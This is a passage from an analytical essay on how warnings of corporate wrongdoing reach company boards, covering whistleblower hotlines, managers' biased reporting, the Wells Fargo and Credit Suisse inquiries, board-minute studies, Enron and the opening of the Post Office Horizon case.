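Soltes found an obstacle in at least one reporting channel at 20% of the companies. Some web links were dead and some emails bounced. One company's supposedly anonymous email line accepted messages only from company accounts. At another, an employee told Soltes it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report. The true share is probably higher, because 19 companies kept their contact details behind a login, where Soltes could not test them.

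Most of the channels that worked produced an answer, and only about 10% of the companies did not respond in time. This counts against the cynical view that companies set up hotlines for show. But the answers were not always reliable. On the car park question, 46 companies gave a ruling without asking for more facts, and they split almost evenly, with 52% saying yes and 47% saying no.

Thirteen per cent of the companies discouraged anonymous reports in their codes of conduct, for example by warning that they might be impossible to investigate. These companies tended to have more regulatory violations and a higher predicted risk of weak financial controls. But companies with a lower predicted risk were more likely to have broken reporting channels, perhaps because few people used them and nobody noticed the fault.

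Soltes tested only whether companies answer their hotlines and reply. The questions described hypothetical events, using words such as "suppose", to avoid triggering costly investigations, so they were milder than a real accusation. The replies don't show whether a company would have investigated a real one. The sample also left out small firms, which probably have worse hotlines.

A company can answer hotline reports promptly and still do nothing about them. Soltes cites ADT, a security company, whose forensic audit manager wrote that the hotline had received more than 100 fraud allegations a year but that nobody had adequately investigated the actionable ones before 2014. One theft scheme drew more than seven calls over two years and cost the company over $100,000. The manager estimated that a proper response to the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. At Wells Fargo, employees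 used the bank's hotline many times to report fraudulent customer accounts, but officers did not follow up.

The anonymity that encourages employees to report problems also makes directors less willing to act on the reports. *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (University of New Hampshire, 2010) describes an experiment in which 83 experienced audit committee members judged an allegation of financial wrongdoing by executives and decided how much to spend investigating it. According to the Journal of Accountancy, they found the allegation less credible when it was anonymous and were less willing to commit resources to it, and a study of 84 senior internal auditors had similar results. This caution is partly rational, since nobody can question an unknown source. Web systems that let an anonymous reporter return to answer questions, as many of the ones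 Soltes used did, reduce this problem.

A hotline tip can still have consequences for senior executives. The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025) describes one at the chemicals company Chemours that led to the departure of the chief executive and chief financial officer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Department of Justice then investigated, although the company said its internal review had found no material misstatements in its accounts.

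### More reports may mean more trust

A director who sees the number of hotline reports double does not know whether the company has more problems or its employees have become more trusting. The number of reports is the number of problems multiplied by the share that employees report. A company with 400 problems gets 40 reports if its employees report 10% of them, while a company with only 200 problems gets 100 reports if its employees report half.

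Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch compared companies' use of internal reporting hotlines with the lawsuits and settlements that followed. Their data came from more than 900 public companies, according to their own summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). National Law Review's *A high number of internal whistleblowers* puts the data at nearly two million reports.

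Companies that used their internal reporting systems more had less legal trouble. An increase in use of one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and a clearly active one, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% lower settlements in the next year, and with 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years. It was not associated with more complaints to regulators. Use was lower at companies with weaker governance and at those whose accounts relied more on managers' discretion, which can be a sign that managers are adjusting earnings.

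Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits. If reports mainly reflected how much was wrong, those companies should have had more. This is good evidence against treating a high count as bad news in itself. It is weaker evidence that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies might have both trusting employees and fewer legal disputes.

Another limitation is that the measure of "use" combines how many employees report, how much information they give and how often managers follow up, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Some or all of the benefit could come from the follow-up, so a company that collected more reports but ignored them might gain little or nothing. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotline services, so the study provides little evidence about companies without such a system. Lawsuits are also far more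 common than catastrophes, so the results may not apply to rare disasters.

Boards need figures that help show whether a change in the number of reports reflects a change in the number of problems or in employees' willingness to report them. A rise in reports suggests more trust if investigators still confirm the same share of them. If reports stop coming from one plant but continue everywhere else, a director should ask why, since the silence could mean that nothing is wrong or that people have given up on reporting.

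### Retaliation

Evidence of retaliation is weaker than evidence that employees fear it. Milliken and colleagues say that earlier research shows whistle-blowers typically suffer in their careers and personal lives. Their own interviewees gave examples. A man in information systems said he raised a concern about some policies, was told to "shut up" and became "a 'yes man'". Others had only witnessed retaliation, including a woman in advertising who said she had seen people verbally abused for raising concerns and doubted that she was strong enough to face the same.

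These accounts establish that retaliation happens, but not how often. Any measured rate would be hard to interpret, because the employees who expect the worst treatment are the least likely to report problems and so are often missing from the figures. A company could have no recorded retaliation because it treats people fairly or because it has frightened them into silence. The employee gossip that Morrison and Milliken describe can also make retaliation seem more common than it is, when employees wrongly blame a missed promotion on an earlier complaint.

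An employee's decision to report depends on the risk they perceive, and small technical failures can raise that perceived risk a great deal. Debra Katz, a civil rights lawyer quoted by Soltes, warned that people who give their company an email address "will frequently become the subject of investigation themselves". An employee who has heard this and finds that the "anonymous" reporting line requires a company email account will probably close the page.

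### Who uncovers fraud, and which channels people use

Researchers have better records of who uncovered fraud than of who uncovered other kinds of hidden trouble. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied corporate fraud in the United States and, as Soltes reports, found that employees detected it more often than auditors, analysts or the media did. Employees see how the company produces the figures that auditors examine each year.

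The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly publishes figures on frauds of all sizes. In the 2016 edition, as Soltes cites it, tips exposed nearly 40% of cases. Those frauds had run for a median of 17 months, compared with 24 months for frauds that external auditors found and 36 months for those that law enforcement found.

Even with a tip, the typical fraud had lasted well over a year. Other methods could catch fraud sooner and with smaller losses. In the 2018 edition, average losses were $50,000 for frauds caught by monitoring within six months, $108,000 for those caught by internal audit within 12 months, $130,000 for those caught by tips within 18 months, and $935,000 for those the police uncovered within 24 months. Part of the difference may arise because elaborate frauds are both harder to spot and more expensive. The figures also exclude undetected frauds.

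Anonymous reporting channels have not clearly increased the share of frauds that employees expose. According to the business magazine strategy+business, a study from the National Bureau of Economic Research found that the share of frauds detected by whistle-blowing fell from 21% to 16% after Sarbanes-Oxley introduced these channels. The share could have fallen without a drop in tips, because auditors and regulators were also under pressure to find more fraud after the scandals that led to the law. But the decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that employees had kept quiet because they lacked an anonymous channel.

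Most people who speak up seem to start inside the company, which gives it a chance to act before a regulator hears from them. Soltes cites the SEC's 2018 figure that 83% of those who brought allegations to its whistle-blower programme had already raised them internally.

Sarbanes-Oxley required hotlines for complaints about accounting and auditing, but fewer than 2% of reports concern accounting, auditing or financial reporting, according to 2016 NAVEX figures that Soltes cites. Many of the rest are about how people treat each other at work. Of the 40 employees whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed, about a quarter said they could speak only to certain people, such as their immediate boss, or only about certain issues, usually their own tasks and projects. An engineer who has doubts about a piece of equipment is therefore more likely to tell her manager than to use a hotline, and the manager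 then decides whether to tell anyone more senior.

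## How warnings change on the way to the board

After an engineer reports a fault to her manager, the warning still has to be passed up through the company to the board. Everyone who handles it can shorten it, reword it or delay it. These changes and delays usually leave little trace, but the banks Wells Fargo and Credit Suisse published inquiries that follow particular warnings almost meeting by meeting.

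### Losing a little at each layer

The economist Oliver Williamson (1967) argued in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* that loss of control limits how large a company can grow. One manager can supervise only so many people, so a growing company has to add layers of management, and those at the top lose some control with each layer.

The same arithmetic applies as a warning moves up through management. If each layer passes on a share *a* of what matters in the warning, the share left after *n* layers is *a*ⁿ. Managers who pass on 90% would probably consider themselves candid, yet after five layers only 59% is left. At 80% per layer, 33% is left (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A company whose managers pass on 80% would have to cut its five layers to two or three to do as well as a five-layer company whose managers pass on 90%.

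These shares are invented and the model is crude. How much of "what matters" a manager has passed on is hard to measure, because a good summary drops nearly all the words and keeps the point. A layer can also add information, as when a specialist explains to a finance director what a corroded valve could do. The model also describes a gradual loss of information, whereas at Wells Fargo most of the damage came from the deletion of a single number.

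Companies add channels that go round the hierarchy, such as internal audit or a hotline. To see how much one helps, treat the 59% as the chance that a warning arrives at all, with each manager either passing it on whole or dropping it. Suppose that a separate channel gets warnings to the board 30% of the time. The board hears nothing only if both routes fail:

- Chance that the hierarchy fails: 1 − 0.59 = 0.41
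- Chance that the separate channel fails: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7
- Chance that both fail: 0.41 × 0.7 ≈ 0.29
- Chance that the board hears: 1 − 0.29 = 0.71

A channel that fails more than two times out of three still raises a warning's chance of reaching the board from 59% to about 71%. Where the hierarchy delivers only 33% of warnings, the same channel raises that chance by more, to 53%.

Multiplying 0.41 by 0.7 is correct only if the two channels fail independently, and often they don't. The manager who blocks a report may also supervise the people who run the second channel, or the people in both channels may share a mistaken belief about the problem. Suppose the second channel works 30% of the time overall, but only 10% of the time when the hierarchy has failed. The chance that the board hears the warning is then 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.1, or about 63%. The second channel adds four percentage points instead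 of twelve, and nobody could tell this from its overall success rate.

### Why managers shade their reports

Some of the loss is accidental, as when BP's managers combined figures from many sites and Texas City no longer stood out. But managers also have reasons to distort what they report. A manager who admits a problem early invites scrutiny that she may think unnecessary, particularly if she expects to fix the problem before anyone needs to know.

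*The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) examined how managers report progress on software projects. More than 60% of the status reports studied were biased, generally towards optimism, according to a summary in *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management*. The same book also mentions the "ninety percent" syndrome, in which managers exaggerate how close a project is to completion.

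A manager might write a gloomy report to get a bigger budget or to make later results look good. A board therefore can't correct for bias by assuming that everything is a bit worse than reported.

*Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on computer systems for government agencies, found that they were more likely to bias their reports when a project was large, important or had too few controls. If managers elsewhere behave similarly, boards get their least reliable reports on the projects that matter most. The survey relied on respondents' accounts of their own reporting, and they may not have admitted all of their bias.

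Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, concluded from share prices that managers, on average, also delay bad news to investors. They reasoned that if managers let bad news build up but release good news at once, share prices should fall more when managers announce bad news than they rise when managers announce good news. They found this pattern for announcements of dividend changes and for managers' own forecasts.

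Prices might also fall more on bad news than they rise on good news simply because investors react more strongly to losses. NYCU's *The Effect of News*, a review of the study, says that Kothari and colleagues ruled out four competing explanations. It also says that the gap between falls and rises narrowed after Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule that stops companies from giving important news to selected analysts or investors first. That fits Kothari and colleagues' account, because companies that can no longer leak good news have more of it left to announce.

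Earlier studies disagreed about whether managers withhold bad news, partly because researchers cannot see what managers know. Mian and Su (2019), in *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?*, estimated hidden bad news from short interest, the number of shares that investors have borrowed and sold hoping the price will fall. Where this measure suggested more hidden bad news, managers disclosed less of it.

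How much managers disclose may also depend on how much trouble the company is in. *The Pros and Cons of Disclosing News in Distressed Organizations* (Desai and Schaupp, 2022) found that managers of healthy companies issued forecasts more often as the company weakened, but managers of distressed companies issued fewer as the distress deepened. Managers may therefore be most open while the trouble is small. Researchers at emlyon business school found that even the most competent managers often delay bad news, partly because reporting it early can reduce executives' pay.

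A manager can tell directors bad news in private without moving the share price, which should make it easier to be candid with them than with investors. But directors can also fire her. The share-price studies therefore make it likely that managers delay bad news to boards too, though they don't show for how long.

### Wells Fargo: how 2,522 became 230

Staff in Wells Fargo's branches had to meet sales goals. Some did so by opening accounts that customers had not asked for, or by moving customers' money between accounts to make new ones look active. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) presents the findings of four independent directors and the law firm Shearman & Sterling, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

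The bank's own investigators had identified the cause by 2004. In August that year, a manager in Internal Investigations, the unit that looked into staff misconduct, wrote a report on the "gaming" of sales figures. Annual cases had grown from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680. Employees felt they could not meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them, so the report recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing the goals.

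The August report went to Wells Fargo's chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and managers in the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. The directors' inquiry found no sign that it went any higher. In December a task force wrote to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches and later the whole division, but its memo left out what the August report had said. Twelve years later, Wells Fargo announced that it would end sales goals.

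Until 2014 only traces of the problem reached the board. Every quarter the directors received a list of the bank's top risks, typically 20 to 40 of them, which never included sales practices. The board's audit committee received audit reports of 50 to 150 pages, which grouped sales misconduct cases with embezzlement and expense fraud. A director who read every page would have come across sales misconduct in most quarters, with almost nothing to mark it as important.

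Senior managers had the totals and found them reassuring. In late 2013, after the Los Angeles Times had written about the branches, chief executive John Stumpf learned that about 1% of the Community Bank's employees were losing their jobs each year for sales violations. He concluded that the other 99% were doing their jobs correctly. But the 1% included only the employees the bank had caught, and it caught about another 1% every year.

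| Date | Figures managers had (dismissals and resignations over sales violations) | What directors heard, and how |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 935 in 2011 and 1,142 in 2012 | Nothing in the quarterly list of top risks |
| February 2014 | About 1,000 a year | Sales practices are a "High" risk, one of 19 in a written report |
| February 2015 | About 1,000 a year | The risk is now "Medium", in the same written report |
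| May 19, 2015 | 1,229 in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014 | 230 dismissals, in a presentation to the risk committee |
| May 2016 | 1,327 in 2014 and 960 in 2015 | The same figures, in a written report to the audit committee |
| September 8, 2016 | About 5,300 since January 2011 | The same figure, from the bank's settlements with regulators and the city of Los Angeles |

The figure of 230 emerged while a briefing for the board's risk committee was being drafted in May 2015. The Los Angeles city attorney had just sued the bank, and Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the committee, wanted a full briefing. Stumpf told the drafters to include the number of employees dismissed. A new draft said about 1% of branch-network staff had lost their jobs over sales violations in 2013 and 2014. A lawyer asked what the 1% was based on, and somebody removed it during a conference call.

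None of the participants the inquiry interviewed remembered the discussion. The inquiry concluded from emails that Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's risk officer, had most likely argued, with Tolstedt's support, that the figure was unreliable. The head of Internal Investigations had defended it and supplied the numbers behind it, 1,229 and 1,293.

The committee therefore heard that an investigation begun in Southern California had led to 230 dismissals. That was accurate but incomplete. Internal Investigations had counted 2,522 dismissals and resignations over the same two years, so the committee was told of about 9% of them. If each layer of management passed on 80% of what it heard, it would take nearly 11 layers to lose that much information. Directors left the meeting thinking that the problem involved 200 to 300 people, largely in Southern California, and most still thought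 so in February 2016, when a board committee set Tolstedt's pay.

The inquiry thought that Tolstedt and her risk officer, Russ Anderson, had not wanted to encourage misconduct and had probably withheld information so that they could deal with the problem on their own terms. Many managers would recognise that motive. When the central risk staff wanted a presentation to describe the current state of the problem, Russ Anderson preferred to do it "verbally", because regulators would see the slides.

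Wells Fargo had several other channels for warnings, and Tolstedt had power over some of them. The Community Bank's heads of risk and personnel both reported to her, with at most a secondary reporting line to head office. When Tolstedt learned that Lisa Stevens, a regional head, had talked to the bank's chief risk officer about sales pressure, she told Stevens to stop.

The remaining channels failed because nearly everyone in them classed the misconduct as "gaming", meaning employees were cheating the bonus scheme, and believed it did customers no harm. The lawyers watched the cost of suits by dismissed employees, which was small. Internal auditors rated the bank's detection of sales violations "Effective" in December 2013, because the system found offenders and the bank dismissed them. By that standard, a rise in dismissals was a sign of good control. In July 2012 the head of corporate security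 emailed senior audit staff about "a spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters". The auditors did not follow it up, and one recipient said he had assumed the sender was doing so.

### Credit Suisse: the numbers arrived without the urgency

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when a single client, Archegos Capital Management, defaulted. Archegos, which managed the fortune of former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, bet on a few companies' shares through swaps, contracts that gave it the gains and losses on shares it did not own. In return, it deposited collateral, called margin, with the bank. In 2019 Credit Suisse agreed to cut the standard margin on these swaps from an average of 20% of their starting value to 7.5%.

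Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), based on an investigation by the law firm Paul, Weiss for a special committee of the board, describes two limits on the bank's risk from Archegos. One capped potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank would lose if Archegos defaulted, excluding the most extreme 5% of cases. The other capped scenario exposure, the loss in a particular market shock.

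| Date | Measure | Limit | Exposure | Exposure as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure | $20 million | Over $200 million | More than 10 |
| July 16, 2020 | Scenario exposure | $250 million | Over $600 million | More than 2.4 |
| July 22, 2020 | Scenario exposure | $250 million | $828 million | 3.3 |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure | $20 million | Just under $530 million | About 26 |
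| September 1, 2020 | Scenario exposure, milder test | $250 million | Nearly $500 million | Nearly 2 |

The bank changed the test before the apparent improvement in the last row. Staff on the business side wanted to judge Archegos by a scenario called "Bad Week" instead of "Severe Equity Crash", and the risk department agreed. Early in 2021 the risk department downgraded Archegos's credit rating but raised both of its limits. It raised the potential exposure limit to $50 million, although the bank's guidance for a client with the new rating was a maximum of $10 million, and doubled the scenario limit to $500 million. An executive who saw only whether a client was over its limit, and by how much, could have missed that the bank had raised the limit.

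The people closest to the account knew something was wrong. Around September 2020, the credit analyst who covered Archegos told his supervisor that the business side's own risk team was too thinly staffed to be reliable and that "a salesperson learning the role" was running it. The team's new head had handled Archegos in sales and marketing for several years. The supervisor agreed that the team was not managing the risk properly. When the two raised the problem with the team, they were told the team was making progress.

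Later that month the case reached a new committee for risky clients, which the bank had set up after losing $214 million on another fund, Malachite. The investment bank's chief risk officer and chief operating officer co-chaired it. The committee's papers showed that Archegos had some of the largest scenario exposures of any hedge fund client. The head of the risk team replied that the bank had already agreed on steps to deal with the breaches and that Archegos had never missed a margin payment. The committee asked to be told of any changes but set no deadline.

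The committee did not discuss Archegos again until March 8, 2021. By then Archegos had positions of $20 billion with the bank, four times those of the next-largest client in that business. The committee told staff to move Archegos to a stricter margin system within a couple of weeks and, if they had made no progress by the middle of the following week, to ask for another $250 million. Two weeks earlier the bank had sent Archegos a proposal that would have required about $1.3 billion. The rules that already applied to Archegos's other account would have required $3 billion more. The head of the risk team knew this figure, but the inquiry found no evidence that he had shared it with the risk department.

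The inquiry found no evidence that any senior executive who attended this committee passed the information further up. Between March 11 and 19, the bank returned to Archegos $2.4 billion of margin held above the required amount, with the approval of both the risk team and the risk department. The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing of Archegos on the evening of March 24, when the fund had run out of cash. Two days later the bank declared it in default.

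On paper, Credit Suisse had two independent checks, the risk team inside the business and the separate risk department. But after the bank changed its method for calculating potential exposure in January 2020, both came to distrust the figures for every client, so when one client's exposure showed as 26 times its limit, neither took the figure at face value. Two checks can fail together in this way even when no manager controls both. The scenario measure, which did not depend on the disputed method, was also far over its limit, but the risk department accepted the milder test for that measure.

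The inquiry found no fraud or ill intent among the bank's staff. The analyst's figures reached the committee mostly intact, but at each stage people treated them as less urgent.

### Who commissioned the inquiries

Both boards commissioned inquiries into failures for which shareholders and regulators might blame the directors themselves. The four directors in charge of the Wells Fargo inquiry were the chair, the vice-chair, another director and Hernandez, whose risk committee had received the 230 figure, according to a briefing for the California State Assembly. American Banker's *Report that cleared Wells Fargo board of misconduct gets a second look* notes that the board also hired a crisis communications firm to manage the report's release.

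A finding that managers misled the board is convenient for directors, and this one was reached without interviewing the most important witness, Tolstedt. She declined to be interviewed, and her lawyers rejected the findings, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017). Bloxham (2017) argued in Fortune's *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that the report largely passed over the board's own part. The week before the report came out, Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, had recommended voting against 12 of the bank's 15 directors (Fox Business, *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*).

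The report is most credible where it goes against the directors. It accepts that they should have demanded more detailed plans from managers and pressed harder for a change in the Community Bank's leadership. It also weakens one of the board's main defences, that directors learned of the 5,300 dismissals only from the settlements in September 2016. The full total may well have been new to them, but four months earlier the audit committee had received written figures that added up to 2,287 dismissals for 2014 and 2015.

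The statement that two top Credit Suisse executives first heard of Archegos on March 24 rests on their own recollection. Information about the risk may also have reached the top another way. The bank ran the Archegos trades from the US but booked them in its UK companies, according to *Final notice from PRA to Credit Suisse*, by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's banking regulator. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* notes that US rules require the board or chief executive of such a unit to review quarterly reports on its risk exposure. Credit Suisse's chief financial officer was also chief executive of the UK companies. It is not known who was responsible for the quarterly reports, and the Paul, Weiss inquiry does not mention the requirement.

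## What directors do with the warnings they receive

After a warning gets past management, directors still have to respond to it by asking a question or changing a decision. Researchers can seldom tell whether they do, because board meetings are private. Most studies of boards infer directors' behavior from public facts, such as the share of independent directors.

### What the minutes of 402 meetings contain

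In *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) studied the full minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at 11 Israeli companies in which the government was a large or sole shareholder. The minutes covered a year at each company between 2007 and 2009 and recorded what everyone present said. Schwartz-Ziv coded 2,459 items by hand, noting whether the directors asked for more information, whether they changed the proposal and how they voted.

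| What the directors did | How often |
|---|---|
| Asked for more information or an update | 8% of items |
| Took an initiative, from revising a lease to writing a new policy | 8.1% of items |
| Had more than one option to choose from | 1% of decisions |
| Did not fully support management's proposal | 2.5% of decisions |
| Voted outright against management (included in the 2.5%) | 0.9% of decisions |

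The first row matters most for warnings, because a warning should at least prompt a question. Meetings had about six items each, so an 8% rate means roughly one request every two meetings. Many items were routine, such as approving earlier minutes, and directors would presumably ask more about an obvious danger. But warnings often look routine when they reach the board. Wells Fargo's directors, for example, received a written report that listed sales practices as one of 19 risks. Most items (58%) were also updates that required no vote, so a board could hear one without deciding anything.

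Low disagreement is harder to interpret. A chief executive who expects the board to reject a plan may change it before the vote, so a unanimous vote can result from the directors' influence. Two of the boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied thought the chief executive's proposed budget should be cut substantially. One demanded a new budget. The other approved the budget after the chief executive said that interfering with it came close to a vote of no confidence, and this was counted as agreement in the figures.

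At another company, the operating figures that the board regularly received got so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them. The directors took many months to agree among themselves that they had the wrong chief executive. The omission was a warning sign, like the missing figures on leaks and overdue inspections at BP.

These boards were unusual in some ways. The government appointed the directors, paid them $185 to $350 a meeting, and did not base reappointment on performance, so they had little to gain financially from challenging managers, but also less to lose. The chief executive attended nearly every meeting but by law could not sit on the board. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach point out that older interview studies of large US companies also found directors avoiding confrontation. They still call the boards they studied "active monitors", because in 63% of meetings the directors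 asked for information, took an initiative or departed from management's proposal.

### Why a chief executive may tell a tougher board less

Appointing directors who will challenge the chief executive, the obvious remedy, could backfire, according to a model in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; final version 2007). In the model, the board both advises and supervises the chief executive, and it depends on him for much of what it knows.

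1. The chief executive learns which set of projects is worth considering. Sometimes the board learns this too, but otherwise it knows only if he tells it.
2. He decides whether to tell the board.
3. The board studies the projects and tries to take over the decision. It tries harder if it is more independent, and also if it is better informed.
4. If the board fails to take over, the chief executive decides, with the help of its advice.

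He wants advice, because it helps him choose a better project. But he also wants to stay in control, and telling the board more makes it likelier to overrule him. He shares what he knows only if

*v*₀ − *v* ≥ *I* × *v* × (*b* − *v*)

The left-hand side is the value of good advice. It equals his uncertainty about the best project without advice (*v*₀, 1/12, or about 0.083) minus the uncertainty that remains after informed advice (*v*). The right-hand side is what he loses by sharing information. *I* is the board's independence, from 0 to 1, and *b* is how much he values control. *I* × *v* is the increase in the chance that the board overrules him once it is informed.

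Suppose the CEO's preferred project differs from the shareholders' by 0.05 on the model's scale, which makes *v* about 0.016, and that he values control at 8. Good advice is then worth 0.067 to him. He would lose 0.051 by sharing information with a board of independence 0.4, so he shares it, but he would lose 0.089 with a board of independence 0.7, so he keeps quiet. He stops sharing at an independence of about 0.53, so a board just above that level learns much less from him than one just below it.

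The result depends on *b*, how much the chief executive values control. In this example, if *b* were below about 4.2, he would share information even with a fully independent board, so shareholders would have no reason to choose a friendlier one. If *b* is very high, a board friendly enough for him to share information may supervise so weakly that shareholders do better with a tough board, even though he withholds information from it. The trade-off also disappears if one body advises and another supervises, as in countries with two-tier boards. Adams and Ferreira suggest that audit committees partly serve the same purpose in the United States and Britain.

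They also assume that the board cannot punish the chief executive for keeping quiet, because part-time directors often do not know what to ask for. That assumption weakens if a board lists in advance what managers must report. If the list includes positive listeria tests, a chief executive who leaves one out has broken a rule, and the directors can dismiss him for it.

The model concerns investment projects, and the problem is probably worse for warnings. News of a defect or a fraud brings the chief executive a lot of scrutiny and little useful advice, so he has less reason to share it than to share a business plan.

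Adams and Ferreira admit that it would be hard to test how much managers tell their boards. The Israeli minutes are evidence against one part of their model, since the directors almost never chose between projects. But the chief executive who treated a budget cut as a vote of no confidence defended his control, much as the chief executive in the model would.

### Do expert directors help?

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and did worse during it. This runs against the view of many reformers, who blamed the crisis on bank directors' ignorance of finance.

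For a 2010 draft paper, Minton and colleagues began with US commercial banks, savings banks and investment banks with more than $1 billion in assets, between 193 and 322 of them each year from 2003 to 2008. They counted an independent director as an expert if he or she worked at a financial institution, had a finance job in another kind of company, taught finance or a related subject, or invested professionally. Experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008, and about a quarter of the banks had none. Two of JPMorgan Chase's 12 independent directors were experts when the crisis began.

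They then compared banks, allowing for size, funding, property lending and other differences. Large banks with more experts on their boards had less capital to absorb losses and more volatile share prices. Their shares did somewhat better in 2006 and clearly worse in 2007 and 2008. The link between expertise and share performance in the crisis faded across all the banks once the researchers allowed for property loans, deposits and mortgage securities, but it remained among banks above the median size. Expertise had no clear link with how much the banks had lent on property, so the experts do not seem to have steered them into the housing market.

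Minton and colleagues suggest that expert directors may have understood that shareholders gain from risk. Deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue shift part of a bank's losses to other people, so a director who understands the bank and serves its shareholders may favour more risk. If so, an expert director would recognise a warning sooner than others but might be more willing to accept the danger.

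It is uncertain whether financial experts on a board cause a bank to take more risk, because banks that already want to take risks may recruit financiers as directors. Minton and colleagues found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts to approve their plans, but they could not rule out other hidden differences between banks. A parallel study by Fernandes and Fich, which measured expertise by years of banking experience, reached very different results. By contrast, *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) covers 200 German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009 and reports that more financial expertise went with more risk and no better performance.

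These studies measured risk and returns, and none recorded how directors responded to warnings. They are good evidence against the claim that expertise automatically makes a board cautious, but they do not show that directors without expertise handle warnings better.

### Do stronger risk officers help?

Another remedy is to give more power to the managers whose job is to watch for danger. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored US banks on how strong and independent their risk management was. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had lower tail risk (exposure to extreme losses), fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns during the crisis years. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk and higher profits in the next.

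An earlier version by Ellul and Yerramilli covered the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies, using hand-collected details of their risk functions. The index uses features such as whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that officer was, and how active the board's risk committee was.

Using the previous year's score helps to show that strong risk management came before the lower risk, but not that the one caused the other. A cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. Suppose there are 50 cautious banks, of which 5% fail, and 50 bold ones, of which 25% fail, and that risk officers make no difference. If strong risk officers work at 80% of the cautious banks and 20% of the bold ones, 9% of the banks with strong risk officers will fail, compared with 21% of the others.

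- Banks with strong risk officers: 40 cautious and 10 bold, with 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 failures expected, or 9%
- Banks without them: 10 cautious and 40 bold, with 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 failures expected, or 21%

The banks with strong risk officers fail less than half as often, even though the officers have done nothing. Most research on boards has the same problem. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach argue in a survey of the field that many studies measure how companies choose their directors together with what the directors then do.

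The evidence for strong risk officers seems better than the evidence for expert directors, because there is a plausible mechanism and the results point in the direction reformers hoped for. But an index based on seniority, pay and committee meetings cannot fully measure a risk officer's strength. Credit Suisse's separate risk department, for example, agreed to judge Archegos by a milder test.

### Enron: directors who knew and approved

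In some disasters the directors had much of the important information. Enron, a US energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of keeping debt out of its published accounts. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) opens its findings with the heading "Fiduciary Failure". According to Time's *Enron's Board Games*, the subcommittee concluded that the board "knowingly allowed Enron to engage in high-risk accounting".

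Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, told the board's audit committee in February 1999 that some of the company's accounting methods were high-risk because others might view them differently. That year the board set aside the company's conflict-of-interest rules so that the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, could run private partnerships that did business with Enron, which put him on both sides of the deals. The directors relied on other managers to check that the terms were fair to Enron.

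"Much that was wrong with Enron was known to the board," the subcommittee wrote, in a passage quoted by The Independent. At its height, Enron had between $15 billion and $20 billion tied up in complex transactions that kept debt off its books. For 2000, the company paid $750 million in bonuses, equal to 77% of its reported net income of $975 million. A director could have noticed this without understanding the transactions.

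Enron's directors were experienced. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, was an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. Wendy Gramm, another member, had been a senior federal regulator, and Time reports that she had promoted a regulatory exemption that benefited Enron some months before she joined its board.

Five Enron directors told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations at a hearing on May 7, 2002 that managers had hidden crucial facts from them, and that the company's auditors and outside lawyers had approved the transactions. A lawyer for the board called the report that followed "very unfair".

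The defence has some merit. Fastow later pleaded guilty to fraud, and directors cannot act on what managers conceal. The senators were also writing after the bankruptcy, when every risky decision looked worse, and their conclusions had no legal effect. But concealment does not explain the conflict of interest, which the board had voted to permit. The professional advice only partly excuses the directors, because an auditor who calls an accounting method permissible but risky is warning them as well as approving it, and they seem to have relied on the approval.

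### The Post Office: directors who could not check the system

Enron's directors could at least read accounts, but the directors of Britain's state-owned Post Office depended on a computer system that none of them could examine. Self-employed branch managers, called subpostmasters, recorded their transactions on this system, Horizon, which the Japanese company Fujitsu supplied. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office demanded that they repay it and prosecuted many of them.

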